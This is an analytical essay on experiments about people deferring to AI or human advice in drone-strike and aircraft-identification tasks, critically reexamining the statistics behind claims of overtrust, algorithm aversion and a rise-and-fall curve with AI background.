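Someone who is 55% confident in their own answer and thinks the robot is 70% accurate should reverse when the robot disagrees, because their first answer then has only a 34% chance of being right. With 72% confidence, which is about the students' true average accuracy, they should keep their answer, because it still has a 52% chance of being right. Someone who thinks the robot is 90% accurate should switch in every row of the table.

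These beliefs are invented, since nobody asked participants for probabilities, but they are plausible. Confidence ratings rose from about 55 to about 71 after the robot agreed. If those ratings were probabilities, the same reasoning would produce that rise for an adviser believed to be right two-thirds of the time. Participants also rated the robot 3.78 out of 5, close to "good", which suggests that they thought it considerably better than chance.

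However, the confidence ratings can't be read as probabilities. With only two possible answers, anyone who thought their answer was less than 50% likely to be right should have chosen the other one. Yet students' average rating for the answers they later reversed was 48.9, so many ratings must have been below 50. A rating of 55 may just mean "moderately sure". The calculation therefore shows that a reasonable person with plausible beliefs could have reversed often, but not that any particular participant was being reasonable.

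The rule also assumes that the two possible mistakes are equally bad, as the briefing implied. But a participant might privately think it twice as bad to kill civilians with their own missile as to let an enemy go. They should then fire only if the chance of an enemy is above two-thirds. Suppose they answer "ally" with 55% confidence, and a robot they think is 70% accurate calls the site hostile. The chance of an enemy is now 66%, so they should change their identification to "enemy" but still withdraw. Judging the mistakes unequally in this way would help explain why participants gave up "enemy" answers more readily than "ally" answers when deciding whether to fire.

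### Could disagreement have exposed the robot?

Six disagreements in 12 trials were weak evidence against the robot even for a participant who knew that they were right 72% of the time. For someone who thought themselves only 55% accurate, they were almost no evidence at all. Even with a robot that is right 90% of the time, that person should expect disagreement in

$$0.55\times0.10+0.45\times0.90=0.46$$

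or 46% of trials. Most of these disagreements would be the participant's own mistakes. A robot that tosses a coin would disagree in 50%, and nobody can tell 46% from 50% in 12 trials. For this participant, six disagreements in 12 favour the coin-tosser over the excellent robot by odds of only 1.04 to 1. If disagreements kept coming at exactly that rate, it would take more than 900 trials for the odds to reach 20 to 1.

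People can spot a bad adviser more quickly by noticing how often it disagrees with them when they are sure. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, argue that people use their own confidence as a substitute for feedback. If someone is certain of an answer, an adviser who contradicts it is probably wrong, but if they are guessing, they learn little about the adviser from a contradiction. Suppose that a drone participant felt 95% sure of four answers and the robot disputed two of them. Those four trials would favour a robot that answers at random over one that is right 90% of the time by about 4 to 1. That is much stronger evidence than someone who is never more than 55% sure could get from all 12 trials.

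Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people can tell how accurate an adviser is without feedback. They had 46 volunteers judge which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, with advice from four virtual advisers, two of them right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half of the volunteers never learned whether an answer was correct, and the better advisers still influenced them more. But these volunteers met each adviser about 100 times and could compare the four, while the drone participants had one robot and 12 trials. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung separated how often an adviser agreed with the volunteer from how often it was right. Without feedback, volunteers' trust ratings followed agreement, not accuracy.

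Experiments with AI advice suggest that disagreement lowers people's trust in an adviser mainly when they feel sure of their own answers. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked 301 online workers to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. People tend to be confident about the kind of cases that came first. The model agreed with the usual answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these 20 cases, depending on the group, but was equally accurate in each group. On ten harder cases that followed, workers whose model had often disagreed were less willing to switch to its answer than those whose model had always agreed.

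In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) instead varied how often an algorithm agreed with people on uncertain cases. Their 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested, and the algorithm matched their predictions on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. The level of agreement made little difference to how much they relied on the algorithm later. The drone task resembles this experiment more than Lu and Yin's, because Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made it hard enough to leave people unsure. It is therefore unsurprising that frequent disagreement did not discredit the robot.

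Participants may still have grown warier of the robot as the session went on. The reported reversal rates pool all 12 trials, but the public data could be used to check this. If people were realizing the robot was unreliable, they should have reversed less often in later trials, especially after it had contradicted answers they were sure of.

### The case for still calling it overtrust

Holbrook and colleagues reasonably reply that the robot had admitted it could make mistakes, and that participants were better at the task than they seemed to think. Students were right 72.1% of the time, but their confidence averaged 55. If they had known how accurate they were, they would have needed to believe the robot was more than 72% accurate before giving way on an average photograph. Their only grounds for believing that were the robot's own claims and its place in a university experiment.

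The warning that the robot could make mistakes is the weaker half of the reply. A robot that is right 95% of the time can also make mistakes, so the warning gave participants no reason to prefer their own judgement. A warning about a particular piece of advice, which the drone participants did not get, may not work either. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) had 175 adults compare the sizes of crowds and identify similar-looking animals with a machine's help. People followed wrong recommendations on tasks that they usually got right, even when the researchers told them that the system's confidence in its prediction was low.

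The point about self-knowledge is stronger, although the gap between 72 and 55 can't measure it because the confidence ratings are not probabilities. Online participants rated their own ability slightly below "fair", which may not have been an underestimate, since they were right 65% of the time on a task where guessing would get 50%. They misjudged the robot much more, rating it "good" when its answers carried no information.

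So a participant could reason correctly from what they believed and still overtrust the robot, because overtrust includes underestimating the chance that a recommendation is faulty. If that is what happened, telling operators to be more sceptical would be a poor remedy, since they would also reject good advice. They would need to know how accurate the system is and how accurate they are without it. Lu and Yin's second experiment suggests that people do use such information. After the first 20 cases, they told 466 new participants that the model had been right in either 50% or 80% of those cases. From then on, how much participants relied on the model depended mostly on that figure, and how often it had agreed with them no longer mattered much. The drone participants had no such figure for the robot or for themselves.

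## Identifying aircraft with advice from an AI or a human: the nine-country experiment

The drone participants got advice only from a robot and had no independent information about how good it was. In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn had about 9,000 adults identify aircraft with advice from an AI in some rounds and a human analyst in others. With each piece of advice, respondents also learned whether the adviser had finished its testing. They changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. The source of the advice made hardly any difference overall, and the information about testing made only a small one. The study appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024.

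### The task

About 1,000 people took part in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The samples represented the adult population, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city residents. Horowitz and Kahn chose the countries partly for their investment in AI and partly to include different regions and forms of government. They justified studying the general public by citing research in which experts' decisions were little better than other people's. The later study of West Point cadets tests that assumption using the same task.

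Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had a guide to telling the two apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. In five practice rounds, they saw the whole aircraft, had no time limit, and learned immediately whether they were right.

Respondents then completed ten timed rounds, with either ten or seven seconds to identify a partly obscured aircraft. The first five were easier because enough of each feature remained visible for a careful person to find the answer in the guide. In the last five, one of the three features was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that respondents could not check by eye whether the advice was correct in these rounds.

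After their first answer, respondents read the opinion of a "team member", for example that a human analyst who was still in training had identified the airplane as friendly. They then saw a reminder of their first answer and gave a final one, with both options listed, so changing an answer took no more effort than keeping it. By contrast, in *Bias in the Loop*, a study of people checking AI suggestions, participants made fewer corrections and accepted more errors when they had to type in the right value themselves.

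### Nine versions of the advice

The adviser was either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". In some rounds participants were told that it had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", and in others that it was "still undergoing testing and being trained" to do so. Apart from the label, the wording was the same for the AI and the human. The advice was right or wrong at random.

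The experiment had nine conditions. Eight of them combined one of two advisers, one of two labels, and either right or wrong advice. The ninth was a control without advice, in which respondents read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

The experiment chose a condition at random for each round, so a typical respondent got advice from the AI four or five times, from the human four or five times, and no advice once. In total, 39,903 rounds had AI advice, 40,255 had human advice and 10,002 had none. Researchers can therefore compare how the same people treat both kinds of adviser. Respondents had to judge each message on its own, because there was no single AI or analyst whose record they could follow from round to round.

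The labels were unrelated to accuracy, since the adviser was right half the time whether it was described as extensively tested or still in training. Respondents who gave more weight to the tested adviser were reacting sensibly to the label, but doing so could not make their answers more accurate. Even taken at face value, the labels were vague, because an extensively tested adviser can still be mediocre. Respondents received no figure for how often the adviser was right, which is the kind of information that Lu and Yin's participants did use.

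### AI against human

Respondents switched more often on the human's advice when both advisers were well tested, but more often on the AI's when both were still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people set different standards for the two. In their explanation, people trust a fully trained person most, but may expect a half-trained person to make more mistakes than a half-trained machine.

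The crossover, if it is real, must be small. The human can be ahead under one label and behind under the other only if the label changes people's response to the human more than their response to the AI. But when Horowitz and Kahn fitted separate regression models to the AI rounds and the human rounds, the label had almost exactly the same effect in both. The table gives these estimates in percentage points of switching.

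| Difference | AI advice | Human advice |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser well tested, not still in testing | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| Harder round, not easier | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Each additional practice round correct | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Woman, not man | +3.5 | +3.4 |

The two estimates for the label each have a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so they are consistent with a slight crossover but not a strong one.

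In another of their models, switching was 4.5 points higher when the adviser was an AI, but most of this gap comes from the control rounds, in which nobody could switch. The model covers all 90,160 rounds and compares those with AI advice to all the others, so the control rounds pull down the average for the others. This alone would have produced a gap of about four points even if respondents had followed the AI and the human equally often. The remaining gap of about half a point is too small to distinguish from chance.

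The nine-country experiment compared AI advice with human advice, which the drone experiments did not, and it showed fairly clearly that people doing this task deferred to a machine about as readily as to a person. This agrees with the average that Zhou and colleagues found across 146 studies. "Automation bias" is therefore a doubtful name for the switching, since most of it would presumably have happened if every adviser had been human.

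The comparison is limited because respondents only read about the AI and the analyst in a survey. They could not watch the analyst hesitate or ask either adviser which feature had been decisive. In a real operations room, people would know much more about a colleague than the label "human analyst" conveys.

The pooled results could also hide national differences. Each regression model gives every country its own baseline, so a country where people switch a lot in general cannot create the effects in the table. But the models estimate a single effect of the label for all nine countries, so if the label had a strong effect in one country and none in another, the estimate would fall somewhere in between.

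### Harder rounds and practice scores

Respondents switched more often in the harder rounds, by 3.5 points with AI advice and 4.1 points with human advice. Reasonable people would be expected to do this, since the hidden feature left them with less information and the adviser might have seen something they had not. But the harder rounds always came last, so fatigue or familiarity with the task may explain part of the increase.

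Higher practice scores, by contrast, went with less switching. When the advice came from an AI, respondents who had got every practice round right switched about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right. Horowitz and Kahn use the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, reasoning that respondents had just seen how well they could do the task.

The score is a poor measure of skill. Respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5. Their scores varied only slightly more than guesses would have, with a standard deviation of 1.21 rather than 1.12, so many perfect scores must have been partly luck. But Horowitz and Kahn wanted to capture confidence, and a lucky perfect score could raise someone's confidence as much as a deserved one.

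Some respondents may have hardly been trying, which would produce a link between high practice scores and low switching even if confidence had no effect. A person who clicks at random gets about half of the practice rounds right and later changes about half of their answers, whatever the adviser recommends. People who pay attention will on average do better in practice and change fewer answers.

Respondents switched for a well-tested human about 24% of the time regardless of their practice score, an exception that carelessness does not explain. Among those with perfect scores, the rate was about 20% for a well-tested AI and 16% for an AI still in testing. These respondents had reason to think they were good at the task, and they switched for an AI less often than others did. The preference for a tested human therefore seems to come mainly from people who had done well in practice.

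Some personal characteristics mattered more than the label. Women switched about 3.5 percentage points more often than men. People further to the right politically were also modestly more likely to follow the AI. Other things equal, the model estimates about six more switches per hundred AI rounds for people at the far right of the political scale than for those at the far left. Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in knowledge and experience of AI. As these increased, switching first rose and then fell.

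### Trust in AI and the reliability label

After the ten rounds, respondents said how far they agreed with seven statements about AI. Four were favourable, such as that AI is exciting, and three were unfavourable, such as that AI is sinister. While 73% agreed that AI has many beneficial applications and 46% that it is more accurate than humans on balance, 43% called it dangerous. Horowitz and Kahn combined the answers into a score for general trust in AI.

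Among people whose trust score was below the median, the label made little difference to how often they switched on the AI's advice. People above the median switched considerably more often when the AI had been extensively tested. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that trust in the technology works as a barrier, because people start to care whether a particular AI has passed its tests only once they have got over their distrust of AI in general. If this is right, publishing test results would do little to persuade the operators who are most reluctant to use a system.

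The scoring allows another explanation. If each statement counts for up to four points, with the unfavourable ones scored in reverse, a person who ticks the same answer seven times gets between 12 and 16 points out of 28:

$$4k+3(4-k)=12+k$$

Here *k* runs from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 4 for "strongly agree". The median score was 16. Respondents who rushed through the questionnaire by ticking a single column would therefore all have scored at or below the median, along with people who really distrusted AI. They would also have ignored the reliability label, because they were not reading it. It is unknown how many people did this, but excluding anyone who gave seven identical answers would be an easy check.

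A smaller problem is that respondents rated AI after the task, so their experience during the task could have changed their opinions, as with the drone participants' ratings of the robot.

Trust may not have made people switch more overall, either. Horowitz and Kahn report that the least trusting respondents were the most averse to the AI's advice. But in the regression models that also control for knowledge and experience of AI, the coefficient for attitudes to AI is negative. If higher values mean warmer attitudes, as they do in the trust score, people who liked AI more switched slightly less often than others with similar knowledge and experience.

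In another study, *Bias in the Loop*, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic. Sceptical participants caught more of the AI's errors, and those favourable to automation accepted more incorrect suggestions. Horowitz and Kahn's trust result cannot show whether more trusting participants made more mistakes, because it is based on how often people switched, not whether they were right to.

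### What 23% means

The main measure counts every changed answer, whether the change corrects a mistake or makes a right answer wrong. Horowitz and Kahn separate the two in a supplementary analysis of knowledge and experience of AI, but their main results on advisers, labels, difficulty and trust combine them.

The 23% is also a switching rate across all advised rounds, including those in which the adviser agreed with the person's first answer. Because the adviser was right at random, it disagreed in about half of these rounds. If people switched only after the adviser disagreed, the reversal rate, meaning the share of disagreements that led to a switch, would be about 46%. Any switches after agreement would make it lower.

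Whether 46% is too high or too low depends on what respondents believed. Suppose they were right 53% of the time in the timed rounds, as they were in practice, and took "extensive testing" to mean 70% accuracy. By the same calculation as for the drone participants, their first answer would have had a 33% chance of being right when the adviser disagreed, so they should have reversed it every time unless they had a particular reason to be sure of it. On these assumptions they followed the tested adviser too rarely, which would be closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias.

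Given the adviser's true accuracy, respondents should have ignored it, but doing so would have gained them very little. A respondent whose first answers were right 53% of the time and who reversed at every disagreement would have ended up right in 47% of those rounds and 53% of the others, a loss of three percentage points overall. The drone participants could lose much more accuracy by reversing, because their first answers were more accurate.

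### The missing baseline

Like the drone experiments, this one had no group that answered twice without hearing advice in between. Horowitz and Kahn's control group answered only once, so it shows how accurate unaided first answers were but not how often people change their answers spontaneously. An unknown part of the 23% has nothing to do with advice.

Spontaneous changes affect some results more than others. Advisers and labels were assigned at random, so these changes should have been equally common with each, and they cancel out when one is compared with another. The small effect of the label and the near-equality of AI and human therefore still hold. The changes do not cancel out when hard rounds are compared with easy ones, because people are more likely to have second thoughts when they are unsure. The same problem applies to comparing good scorers with poor ones, or trusting respondents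 with suspicious ones.

Kahn and colleagues later reanalysed 702 of the respondents, all aged 25 or under with some university education, for comparison with the cadets. Their figures raise the possibility that spontaneous changes were common. A summary table shows this group switching in 23% of advised rounds, but the text gives 11.6% and does not explain the difference. If the lower figure includes only changes to the adviser's answer, about half of the changes came after the adviser had agreed, and advice cannot account for them. If it includes only changes to a wrong answer, the difference does not suggest spontaneous changes. Counting the switches that followed agreement would show which explanation is right. Such switches were rare in the drone experiments.

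### Right and wrong switches among 702 respondents

For the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the reanalysis does separate correct advice from wrong advice. Respondents followed wrong advice in 143 of 1,592 rounds, or 9.0%. This understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the total includes rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate, using a model limited to rounds with wrong advice, that respondents followed it 18.2% of the time.

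The 18.2% average understates how often the AI misled people who could be misled, because it includes respondents who had already given the same wrong answer as the AI and had nothing to change. If slightly more than half of the first answers were right, respondents gave up roughly a third of the right answers that the AI contradicted. These were the easier rounds, so they could have checked those answers against the guide.

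Kahn and colleagues also report that respondents rejected right advice in 718 of 1,592 rounds, or 45.1%, and call this algorithm aversion. But 718 is too many for all of these to be rejections of right advice. The 1,592 rounds are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the AI would have been right in about 800 of them. A person can reject right advice only after first giving a wrong answer. For 718 of those 800 rounds to be rejections, about nine in ten first answers would have had to be wrong, yet respondents got half of the practice rounds right.

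The count must therefore include many rounds in which the respondent's first answer and the AI's advice were both right and the respondent kept the answer. Those rounds are not evidence of aversion. If about half of the first answers were wrong, genuine rejections could not have exceeded about 400, or a quarter of the rounds. The comparison of 45.1% with 9.0% does not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people were much more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice.

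### Identifying is not firing

Respondents in the nine countries identified each aircraft as friendly or enemy but did not decide whether to shoot. A person can call an aircraft an enemy while expecting someone else to check before anybody fires. The drone participants, by contrast, had to fire the missile or withdraw.

The measure also counts a switch from "friendly" to "enemy" the same as a switch from "enemy" to "friendly", although the first could lead to an attack on one's own side and the second could let an attacker through. The main results do not separate the two, so they do not show whether people who were only identifying aircraft were, like the drone participants, more willing to give up an "enemy" answer than a "friendly" one.

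## How knowledge and experience of AI change the tendency to follow it

Horowitz and Kahn ran the nine-country experiment mainly to find out how a person's background in AI affects their willingness to follow it. They predicted that reliance would rise with background and then fall. People who know nothing about AI would distrust it and tend to reject its advice. Those who know a little would rely on it too much, because they have learned what it can do but not where it fails, and those who know a lot would rely on it about as much as its performance warrants. The prediction draws on psychological research into a "beginner's bubble", in which a little learning makes people overconfident and further learning reduces that overconfidence.

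In the published estimates, respondents with the least background in AI switched their answers in 20% of rounds with AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% among those with more background, then dropped to 16% among those with the most. The evidence for the rise is fairly good, but the fall is much less certain because very few respondents knew that much about AI.

### The AI background index

The AI background index runs from 0 to 1 and combines three scores that also run from 0 to 1:

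$$\text{index}=\tfrac15\,\text{knowledge}+\tfrac25\,\text{familiarity}+\tfrac25\,\text{experience}$$

Kahn and colleagues reused the questions for their study of cadets and printed them in full. The knowledge score comes from two quiz questions. In one, respondents tick every correct statement in a short list, such as "Machine learning is a type of artificial intelligence". The other is about what types of AI there are, and the expected answer is presumably "Supervised, Unsupervised and Reinforcement Learning". Those are types of machine learning, so an expert who read the question strictly might have picked "None of the above".

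The familiarity score is based on a person's exposure to AI. The options range from having heard about it in the news or from friends, to following AI news closely, to having extensive experience in AI research or development.

One experience question is about programming. The others cover nine applications, including translation websites, film recommendations, search engines, phone assistants and self-driving cars. Respondents say whether they have used each one and whether they think it uses AI. The score depends on both answers, so it is partly another test of knowledge.

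Horowitz and Kahn gave the quiz the smallest weight because it was so hard. Only 25 of 9,016 respondents got both questions completely right. If everyone had guessed, ticking each of the three statements with a 50% chance and picking one of the five answers to the other question at random, about 225 would have got perfect scores. Many people presumably ticked a single statement or chose "I don't know".

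With these weights, the index measures exposure to AI much more than understanding of it. A respondent who got every quiz question wrong could still score 0.8, while one who got full marks but had no familiarity or experience would score 0.2, which is about average. This makes the index a poor test of the hypothesis, which holds that experts rely on AI to an appropriate degree because they understand its limits.

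### How the curve rises and falls

Horowitz and Kahn estimated one curve for the index and one for each of its parts, holding respondents' other characteristics at their averages. The table gives the predicted switching rates in rounds with AI advice.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
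| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

On the familiarity measure, people at the top of the scale, who include AI researchers, follow AI advice slightly more often than people who have barely heard of AI, but on the other measures they follow it less often.

The curves come from logit models, which are a standard way to model a yes-or-no outcome. If *P* is the probability of switching and *x* is the index, the model for the index is

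$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=c+1.289x-1.547x^2$$

where *c* stands for the constant and the other characteristics. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of switching. On the right, the term in *x* pushes the odds up as background increases. The squared term pulls them down, weakly at first and then more strongly. The curve peaks where the two effects balance:

$$x=\frac{1.289}{2\times1.547}\approx0.42$$

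The next table traces the curve using these coefficients, starting from the published 20%. The median, upper quartile and highest score are also published, but the shares above 0.42 and 0.60 are estimates that assume a smooth distribution with the published mean (0.23) and standard deviation (0.15).

| Index | Predicted switching | Respondents with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Nearly all |
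| 0.20 (median) | 23% | 50% |
| 0.31 (upper quartile) | 24% | 25% |
| 0.42 (peak of the model) | 25% | About 12% |
| 0.60 | 24% | About 2% |
| 0.86 (highest actual score) | 19% | None |
| 1.00 | 16% | None |

The published 16% is therefore the prediction for a hypothetical person with a perfect score. The highest-scoring respondent had a predicted rate of about 19%, almost the same as a complete novice's. (Horowitz and Kahn give the top score as 0.86 in one place and 0.90 in another, but the prediction rounds to 19% either way.) Up to a score of 0.60, which covers all but about 2% of respondents, the predicted rate rises by nearly five percentage points and then falls by about one.

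The 16% for knowledge applies to real participants, but only to the 25 with perfect quiz scores. Together, they would have had about 110 rounds of AI advice.

### Two different peaks

Horowitz and Kahn also plotted the average switching rate at each level of the index, without a model. This rate peaked at an index score of roughly 0.2, around the mean and median, then decreased and levelled out above 0.31. In the model, the peak is at twice that score.

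They attribute the difference to the model's control variables, its separate baseline for each country, and its clustered standard errors. The control variables and baselines could change the curve, but clustered standard errors change only the margin of error around it. For example, women switched more often than men, so if men tend to score higher on the index, part of the decline in the simple averages would be due to sex rather than background.

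The model also covers only 26,214 of the 39,903 rounds with AI advice, probably because many respondents answered "don't know" to statements about AI or did not state their politics. People who know little about AI are the most likely to answer "don't know", so the model may leave out many novices.

The form of the equation also matters, because a curve with a squared term must be symmetrical around its peak on the log-odds scale. It cannot climb quickly to 0.2, dip, and then level out, as the simple averages did.

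The effect of training depends on where the peak is. If it is at 0.2, half the public is already past it, and learning more about AI should make them switch less. If it is at 0.42, nearly nine in ten people are still below it, and a short course on AI might make them more likely to follow bad advice. West Point cadets, who averaged 0.41 on a reweighted version of the index, would be past the peak in the first case and almost exactly at it in the second.

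### Testing for a fall

Both coefficients in the model are statistically significant, and the turning point is inside the range of the data. Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, argue that these results are not enough to prove a rise and fall, though researchers often treat them as proof. A relationship that rises and then only flattens out can produce the same results, because the fitted curve has to keep bending.

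Their remedy is to test the slope at both ends of the range. To show a rise and fall, the curve must have a statistically significant upward slope at the low end and a statistically significant downward slope at the high end. In their example, which relates national income to inequality, the squared term was 2.9 standard errors from zero, but the downward slope at the high end was only 1.85 standard errors from zero, just above the roughly 1.65 the test requires.

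The nine-country curve clearly passes the test at the low end, where its slope is 2.7 standard errors above zero. The result at the high end depends on the correlation between the errors in the two coefficients, which the regression table does not give. The published mean and standard deviation suggest a correlation of about −0.95. If so, the slope is about 2.0 standard errors below zero at the highest actual score, which passes, but only about 1.6 below zero at 0.60, which narrowly fails. Lind and Mehlum suggest testing inside the range when researchers want to be sure that a turn is more than a marginal phenomenon. Here, the fall is significant only if the test extends to scores that almost nobody had.

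Under the same assumption, the 90% confidence interval for the model's turning point is about 0.34 to 0.62. This interval excludes 0.2, so chance variation is not a good explanation for the gap between the two peaks.

The psychologist Uri Simonsohn points out in *Two-lines* (2017) that Lind and Mehlum's test is valid only if the true relationship has the form of the fitted equation. If the true relationship is logarithmic, rising ever more slowly but never falling, a model with a squared term can wrongly show a fall every time. Simonsohn instead fits one straight line to the low scores and another to the high scores. He concludes that there is a rise and fall only if the lines slope in opposite directions and each slope is significant by itself. An algorithm chooses where to divide the data so that the weaker line has a better chance of reaching significance.

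A later example closely resembles the nine-country data. *Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) reanalysed a study of 188 workers which had concluded that moderate use of AI makes people most creative. The squared term was significant, but the two-line test found no sign of a fall (p = 0.81). More than a third of the workers were near the bottom of the scale for AI use, and fewer than a tenth were near the top. To fit a steep rise among the light users, the model's curve had to bend downwards among the heavy users. When Simonsohn removed the lightest users and kept all the heavy users, the fall disappeared.

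Horowitz and Kahn's respondents also cluster at the low end, with three-quarters of them below 0.31. A steep rise among novices could therefore have produced the apparent fall among experts. The simple averages are evidence against this explanation, because they also declined after their peak and don't depend on a fitted equation. But they don't adjust for other differences between people with more and less background. Horowitz and Kahn do not report a two-line test with the same controls, which would be a fairer check.

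### Is the curve about AI at all?

Horowitz and Kahn fitted the curves only to rounds with AI advice. The theory is about trust in AI, so it gives no reason to expect the same pattern when the adviser is a human analyst. The same respondents also completed about 40,000 rounds with human advice. If their switching rose and fell with AI background in those rounds too, something other than their attitude to AI would have to explain it.

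One possible explanation for the peak in the middle of the index is careless answering, which could also explain the link between practice scores and switching. People who clicked at random would switch about half the time. They would also tend to get a middling score on the index, because they would claim some programming, some exposure to AI and a few of the applications. Suppose careful respondents switch 20% of the time whatever their background. If one in six of the people in the middle clicked at random, and nobody at either end did, the rate in the middle would be 25%, as high as the published peak.

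There is no direct evidence that careless respondents created the peak, and the model's control for practice scores would remove part of their effect. But the peak is only five points above the starting rate, so it would not take many of them to create it. Fitting the same curve to the human advice would help settle the question, because people who click at random ignore who is advising them.

### Switching less and switching well

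Under the hypothesis, people with a moderate background in AI rely on it too much and experts rely on it appropriately. A switching rate can't show either, because it counts both corrections and new mistakes. The experiment also doesn't define a correct rate against which 20% would be too low or 25% too high. If 20% among novices indicates algorithm aversion, then 16% among experts would indicate even more.

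A supplementary analysis by Horowitz and Kahn better supports the part about experts. They distinguished good switches, in which correct advice led a respondent to fix a wrong answer, from bad ones, in which incorrect advice led a respondent to abandon a right answer. Among people who got at most two of the five practice rounds right, the share of good switches rose with AI background, from around 50% to nearly 70%.

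The adviser was right at random, so people who switched indiscriminately would achieve 50% if half of their first answers were right. To reach 70%, they would have to give up their wrong answers about 2.3 times as often as their right ones. If the figure is reliable, respondents with more background were considerably better at judging when to follow the advice. That ability is much closer to appropriate reliance than a low switching rate is.

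But the figure probably depends on very few people. If about 2% of respondents scored above 0.60 on the index, that is about 180 people, and fewer than half of them would have had low practice scores. At the usual switching rate, they would have made fewer than 100 switches on AI advice, so the margin of error would be at least ten percentage points either way. The analysis also leaves out everyone who kept their first answer, so it can't show whether experts were any less likely than novices to reject good advice.

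It is also unclear why a background in AI would help someone judge advice about the shape of a wing, since the respondents had no information about how this AI worked or what kinds of mistakes it made. People with more background may have paid closer attention or been better at checking the picture against the guide.

### The Dunning-Kruger label

Horowitz and Kahn describe their result as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect. In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who perform badly at a task tend to overestimate how well they did. Showing the effect requires measuring both how good people are and how good they think they are.

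Respondents in the nine-country experiment took a quiz about AI but did not estimate how well they had done, so the results don't show whether those in the middle of the index overrated their knowledge. The familiarity questions come closest to measuring people's confidence in their knowledge, but they cover what people have read, heard or done, and a person can follow AI news closely without claiming to understand AI. The quiz was also too hard to separate experts from people who knew a moderate amount, with only 25 perfect scores.

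The claim that overconfidence leads people to follow the AI also needs an argument. Someone who overrates their understanding of AI might trust it too much, or might feel qualified to overrule it. In the same experiment, people who had reason to feel confident about identifying aircraft switched less often. Calling this a Dunning-Kruger effect therefore seems to conflate confidence in oneself with confidence in the machine. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes the finding as overconfidence in AI, which fits the theory better but is not what Kruger and Dunning studied.

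*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) surveyed about 380 students on how they use language models. Students who depended more on the models were also more confident in their own ability, but this link was weaker among students who knew more about AI. This is consistent with knowledge of AI limiting overconfidence. However, the difference was small, and the link between relying on the models and reported originality was stronger among students who knew more about AI. The survey did not test whether anyone followed wrong advice.

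### Later evidence

Kahn and colleagues came closest to a replication when they compared cadets with young, university-educated members of the original sample. In 870 of the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, they found no significant relationship between AI background and following the AI's advice (coefficient 0.069, standard error 0.116).

This is not evidence for or against the curve. The model had no squared term, so it could only detect a steady increase or decrease, and a rise followed by an equal fall would average out to zero. The estimate was also imprecise. If the index was standardised, as the similar standard errors of the other predictors suggest, one standard deviation more background could have gone with anything from 15% lower to 35% higher odds of following the wrong advice.

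In a German experiment, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) compared people with and without experience of AI. The 283 online participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant answered 15 cases, saw an AI's suggestion for each one, and answered again. The AI was right in 11 of the 15, and participants received no feedback. Most of them also saw an explanation of the AI's suggestion, presented as highlighted data, a bar chart or text.

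| When the AI disagreed | AI experience | No AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed a right answer on wrong advice | 32.3% | 40.2% |
| Reversed a wrong answer on right advice | 47.1% | 51.0% |

People with AI experience were misled less often, by about eight percentage points, but they also accepted corrections less often, by about four points. Spillner and colleagues ask whether these participants were better at judging the AI's explanations or just more sceptical in general. The figures suggest that they were mostly more sceptical, and perhaps slightly better judges.

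The gain in accuracy was probably tiny. Participants' first answers were right 65.5% of the time, and the AI was right 73% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, the AI was right in about 59% of disagreements. The rates in the table then imply that people with experience ended with the right answer in about 56% of disagreements and people without it in about 55%, so both groups would have done better by always following the AI.

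Most of the difference in susceptibility came from written explanations, which misled 73.3% of inexperienced participants who had started with the right answer but only 36.9% of experienced ones. Across all conditions, AI experience had no statistically significant effect on how often people reversed. Bar charts misled 59.0% of experienced participants, more than any other format. Experience may therefore protect people against some kinds of persuasion but not others.

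These results fit the downward half of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, but they can't confirm its shape, because Spillner and colleagues compared only people with and without AI experience, and finding a peak requires at least three levels. The inexperienced participants were also easier to sway, whereas under the original theory, people with no background should be the most resistant. The inexperienced participants may not match the theory's no-background group, since an online worker in 2025 who reports no experience of AI has probably still heard a good deal about it.

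### Whether the curve still holds

The original respondents were members of the public surveyed in 2022, when many people had never knowingly used an AI chatbot. Kahn and colleagues did not survey the public again before comparing these respondents with cadets surveyed in 2025. They argue that the comparison is reasonable because the average person is still at an early stage of learning about AI, so the public's position on the curve has probably not changed much. But they also say that some of the cadets' higher scores must come from greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. If exposure raised the cadets' scores, it has presumably raised other people's too.

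The curve does not clearly show whether people will rely on AI more or less as it spreads. If reliance peaks at a score of 0.2, the spread of AI should by now be making most people more cautious, but if it peaks at 0.42, many people who used to distrust AI are moving towards the point where they follow it most readily. The same score also no longer describes the same kind of person, because using a chatbot was a sign of interest in technology in 2022 and is now ordinary.

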